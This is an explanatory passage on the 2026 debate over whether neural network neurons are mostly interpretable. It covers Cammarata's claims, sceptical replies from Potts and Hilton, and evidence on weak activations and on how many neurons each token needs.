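In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. A famous example is a neuron in an early image classifier that responds to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that both share. Almost no neurons in the last layer of that classifier had seemed interpretable. Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% of them are interpretable after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data.

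For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis, and other researchers are sceptical. *Media Monitor* quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

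A neuron's main job may also explain less of its behavior than it seems to. Oikarinen and Weng found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small part of its effect on the output. Weaker activations often have other meanings, as Elhage and colleagues also noticed, so a person who names a neuron after its strongest examples can be wrong about most of what it does.

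Another obstacle is the number of neurons that need explaining. A companion paper to Cammarata's essay kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in one model's active experts, and the loss rose by 2.9%. At a loss of 2 nats, that would raise perplexity by about 6%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons.

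If ordinary neurons are as readable as Cammarata believes, designs such as SoLU and sparse activations lose most of their purpose, because readable neurons are their main benefit. Weight-sparse models would keep an advantage in the connections between neurons, where explanations of dense models still mostly fail. Concept bottlenecks would lose less, because their designers choose the concepts before training. Someone studying an ordinary model has to work out what each neuron represents and may not find the concept they need.
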